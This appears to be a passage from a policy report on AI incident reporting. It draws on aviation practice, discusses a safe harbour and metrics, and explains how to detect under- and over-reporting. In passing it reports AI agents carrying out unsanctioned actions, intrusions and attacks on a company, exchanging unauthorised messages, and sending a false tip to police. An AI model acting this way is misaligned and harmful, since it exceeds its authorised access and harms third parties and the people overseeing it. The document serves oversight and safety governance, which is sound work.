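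Logs matter for the same reason. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company had not released the logs of its three incidents. Without them, no outsider could test its claim that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the intrusions. Casar also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and whose job it was to read them. Sidhu and colleagues propose that developers also preserve organisational records, such as who approved a change and how staff passed on warnings.

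Storing text is cheap. If each of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs produced 10 megabytes, the total would be 1.4 terabytes, which would cost about $30 a month to store at common cloud prices. Network recordings, users' private conversations and copies of old models are harder to keep. The logs also have to be stored where the agents can't access them, and under the federal practices they should be tamper-resistant.

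The last recommendation may be the most burdensome, because a developer may have to stop work to repair a fault. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards.

### The aviation model

Politicians and developers often point to aviation as a model. Singapore's prime minister did so when he proposed his pilot programme (AsiaOne). His digital minister, Josephine Teo, had already said that AI may eventually need a similar safety regime (Lee, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, 2026). In the same week of September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named the US aviation regulator and accident investigators as models worth copying (The News International, *Altman says AI accidents are coming*, 2026).

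The international rules for investigating air accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO. They work like this:

1. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, through a body independent of its aviation regulator.
2. The countries that registered, operate, designed and built the aircraft can each appoint a representative.
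3. The investigators look for causes in order to prevent another accident. They do not assign blame or liability, which courts can still do separately.
4. They normally send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if they can.
5. An authority that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to say what it will do about it, or why it will do nothing.

Annex 13 also covers serious incidents, in which an accident was highly probable but did not happen.

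The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects reports of much smaller events. On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airlines.

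The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to their own regulator, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over running it. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report. Analysts read it, contact the reporter if they need more information, and then remove the name and return the identifying part of the form.

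With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use these reports to punish anyone. It also waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days and has no recent record of violations. Accidents and crimes do not qualify. Wei and Heim note that the system had received more than two million reports by 2023, an average of about 115 a day.

### Where the comparison fails

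If a wing breaks, aviation investigators can use settled engineering science to test the metal and calculate the load it should have withstood. Nobody can yet calculate from a model's weights why an agent decided to attack a company. OpenAI and its outside investigators attributed different motives to the same agents. Wei and Heim add that unsafe behaviour in a model is probabilistic and harder to remove than a security flaw, which a developer can patch.

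Similar aircraft also make millions of flights over decades, so one finding can protect passengers for years. A developer may replace a frontier model within months, so a final report a year after the incident might describe a model that nobody uses any more. AI investigators should aim to finish within about three months and concentrate on things that outlast a model, such as test environments, monitoring and contracts with suppliers.

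Unlike air-crash investigators, AI investigators can put the same model back in the same situation a thousand times and see how often it misbehaves. Anthropic had begun such experiments on its own incidents, according to Casar, but had said little about the results.

Confidential reporting may be harder to copy than investigation. Wei and Heim describe a railway version of the ASRS, also run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined it, and some withdrew because they thought it ineffective. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. They also have almost no unions, and unions help to run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. There are so few frontier developers that even one refusing to join would leave a large gap.

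Incident reports alone would not have made flying safe. People who praise aviation's culture of learning sometimes leave out the role of regulators, who have to certify an airliner before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards. Most countries require no comparable approval for a frontier model.

### A safe harbour for AI

Developers would gain most from a safe harbour, while prosecutors and people with claims for damages could lose some of their evidence. Its terms therefore need to be narrow. A pilot could borrow from the ASRS and protect a developer that meets four conditions:

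- It reports within 72 hours of discovering the incident, and before anyone else has linked the incident to it.
- It did not cause the incident deliberately.
- It preserves the logs and lets investigators see them.
- It tells the truth and corrects its errors.

In return, the authority would waive fines for mistakes the developer reported, and courts could not use the report itself as evidence. Courts could still obtain the underlying logs and emails, and victims could still sue. A company that came forward only after a journalist called would not qualify. OpenAI probably would have qualified in July, because it took responsibility a day after linking its agents to the attack, before anyone had named it.

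Some evidence suggests that legal protection encourages reporting. In a survey of healthcare workers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report. Survey answers are weak evidence of what a company with a well-funded legal team would do, which is a good reason to start with a pilot. IAPS suggests that auditors approved by the regulator could help detect false reports.

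A national safe harbour may not protect a developer once its report is shared with other countries. If Britain promised not to fine a developer over an incident report and then sent the report to Canada, a Canadian regulator could use it to open a case. Members of the channel should promise not to use a shared report as evidence against the developer that wrote it. They could still investigate the incident using their own evidence.

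### What separates learning from collecting

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven design choices. The right-hand column below applies them to a channel for frontier AI:

| Design choice | Options | What suits the channel |
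|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning, with fines handled elsewhere |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, companies, employees, governments and others | Many senders; a recipient that does not regulate |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security, with stricter secrecy for security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazards, situations that expose people to them, near misses, harm | Near misses and harm |
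| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for serious events, voluntary for the rest |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, publication, audits or regulatory action | Sharing, followed by checks on repairs |

Whether the policy goal is learning or accountability affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both, because a company that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. Aviation separates the two goals. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no regulatory power, and manufacturers cooperate partly because they want to know what it finds. An AI channel could copy this by letting testing institutes such as Britain's AISI investigate, while regulators run separate cases.

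Accountability can still prevent harm on its own. A study of US laws that make companies report data breaches to state attorneys general found that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. But companies look for gaps in the wording. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption to avoid reporting even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this gap, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Companies could also use California's condition that someone must be injured to avoid reporting.

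Reporting systems that learn from incidents also draw on many sources. One study estimated that the FAA received reports of about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. For AI, hosting companies and victims could similarly report incidents and add details to existing reports.

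Reports then have to lead to analysis, repairs and a check that the repairs worked. Wei and Heim consider this process immature in AI. Public databases have helped researchers classify incidents, but they often lack the facts an engineer would need to prevent the next one. Their study did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, and its cases are all American, so it is a better guide to designing a channel than to estimating how much the channel would improve safety.

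### Why counting incidents misleads

The obvious way to judge the channel is to see whether the number of incidents falls. Mengesha and colleagues identify four problems with such counts and offer a remedy for each:

1. Analysts count different things under the same name. They should fix the question in advance by stating who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period.
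2. A rising count can mean that systems are more dangerous or just that more people use them. Analysts should estimate harm and use separately.
3. Missing data can look like safety. Analysts should state how strong their evidence is, and decline to answer if experts cannot narrow the plausible range to a factor of 100.
4. Totals depend on how many incidents people report. Trends are more reliable, because a constant bias cancels out.

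The researchers tried the method on US users' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The harmful event was a reply that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Estimates based mainly on OpenAI's figures were different. Conversations with harmful replies rose by a factor of about 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but all conversations on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share with a harmful reply therefore fell from 60% to 33%.

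Mengesha and colleagues call this trend "mitigating", meaning more use but less harm per use. Their model gives that label a probability of only 59%, partly because they had to assume that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. Even with less harm per use, about 1.6 million more people received a harmful reply, if each had one such conversation.

The summer's tests show the same problem with frontier models. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, while Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or 0.002%. The first rate is almost 4,000 times the second, but AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, while Anthropic meant to give its agents none. A fair comparison would count only runs in which an agent could reach a real system. Casar asked Anthropic which models, dates and types of test its total covered, but did not get a full answer.

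Trends will not help much in the channel's first year either, because the bias is constant only if reporting habits stay the same. The channel is meant to change those habits, so an early rise in reports would probably be a good sign.

### Measures that governments can use

It is more useful to measure how quickly information moves and whether anyone acts on it. The figures below are invented, for a channel in its first two years:

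| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents recorded | 24 | 40 |
| Test runs in which an agent could reach real systems | 2 million | 5 million |
| Incidents per million such runs | 12 | 8 |
| Median time from event to discovery | 45 days | 20 days |
| Median time from discovery to notice abroad | 6 days | 2 days |
| Incidents that authorities first learned of from the press | 9 (38%) | 6 (15%) |
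| Recommendations carried out within 90 days | 12 of 30 (40%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Repeats of a known failure | 6 (25%) | 4 (10%) |

The number of incidents rose by two-thirds, but almost everything else improved. This assumes for simplicity that all the incidents happened in tests. Incidents in everyday use would need a different denominator, such as the number of tasks agents carried out.

The time a company takes to discover an incident needs its own measure, because a company can report promptly after discovery and still be very late. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, perhaps a week or two later. By then the police had held the false tip for more than two months.

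The clock for discovery should start when anyone at the company first notices the problem, even if that person does not understand it. At OpenAI, a team saw the agents' unauthorised messages in late May but did not escalate the matter. If the clock had started only when managers recognised an incident, the figures would not have included that delay.

Medians are better than averages here. If five notices take one, one, two, three and 60 days, the average is over 13 days, although four of the five arrived within three. The channel should also publish the longest delay, since the slowest notice may be the most important.

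A recommendation counts as carried out only when someone has checked the repair, for example by running the old attack against the new test environment. A promise to "review procedures" doesn't count. Recipients may have good reasons to refuse, so refusals with reasons need to be counted separately from failures to reply.

An incident counts as a repeat if a learning report had described its cause to the organisation concerned at least 30 days earlier. If one fault affects 50 customers of the same model, officials should record one failure and 50 places where it occurred. Recording 50 separate failures would wrongly suggest that 49 warnings had been ignored.

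With only 24 incidents, one case changes a percentage by about four points. Officials should read the individual cases before they treat a small improvement as meaningful.

### Signs of under-reporting

A sudden run of disclosures after one company comes forward is a warning sign. Matias and Zhang point to the run that followed OpenAI's announcement.

A set of reports is also suspicious if most of them describe actual harm, because near misses are much more common than harm in other industries. Silence from a large developer is suspicious as well. If comparable companies send an average of four reports a year, and incidents occur independently at a steady rate, a similar company has about a 2% chance of sending none in a given year.

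Epidemiologists estimate unseen cases by comparing two lists, and the people running the channel could do the same. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year, outsiders (victims, researchers and journalists) find 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Developers reported two-thirds of the incidents that outsiders found. If they also reported two-thirds of all incidents, the true total is 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing. The number missing is probably larger, because both lists tend to include spectacular incidents and omit quiet ones.

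Outsiders' reports are essential for this, because a channel that accepted reports only from developers would have no second list to compare with the developers' own. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Auditors can also look for incidents in a developer's records, but random checks are likely to miss rare events. If each of Anthropic's three incidents had been confined to one run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. Auditors should start with runs that show unexpected traffic to outside addresses. They should also ask why any records are missing, since Wei and Heim warn that companies afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records.

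### Signs of defensive over-reporting

Some companies may report too much so that nobody can later accuse them of hiding something, which adds reports without adding useful lessons. These companies tend to file just before the deadline, repeat the same text, answer "unknown" to questions they could easily answer, and give every event the highest plausible grade.

Suppose a developer sends 500 reports in a quarter and two of them (0.4%) lead to a warning or a repair. At 20 minutes each, an official needs 167 hours to read them all, or about a month of work. Suppose another developer sends 20 reports and five of them (25%) prove useful. Authorities could publish the percentage of reports that prove useful for each type of event, without naming companies, to show developers which reports help.

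The Frontier Model Forum (2026) would leave most near misses to voluntary channels, but periodic reports are a less drastic remedy. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for events that don't need a rapid response, because they save developers time and let engineers deal with the problem first. A developer could report serious near misses immediately and list minor ones in a quarterly table, one per line.

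However, the share of useful reports should not become a target. A company could raise it by withholding every doubtful case, such as when an engineer notices odd messages between agents and does not yet know what they mean.
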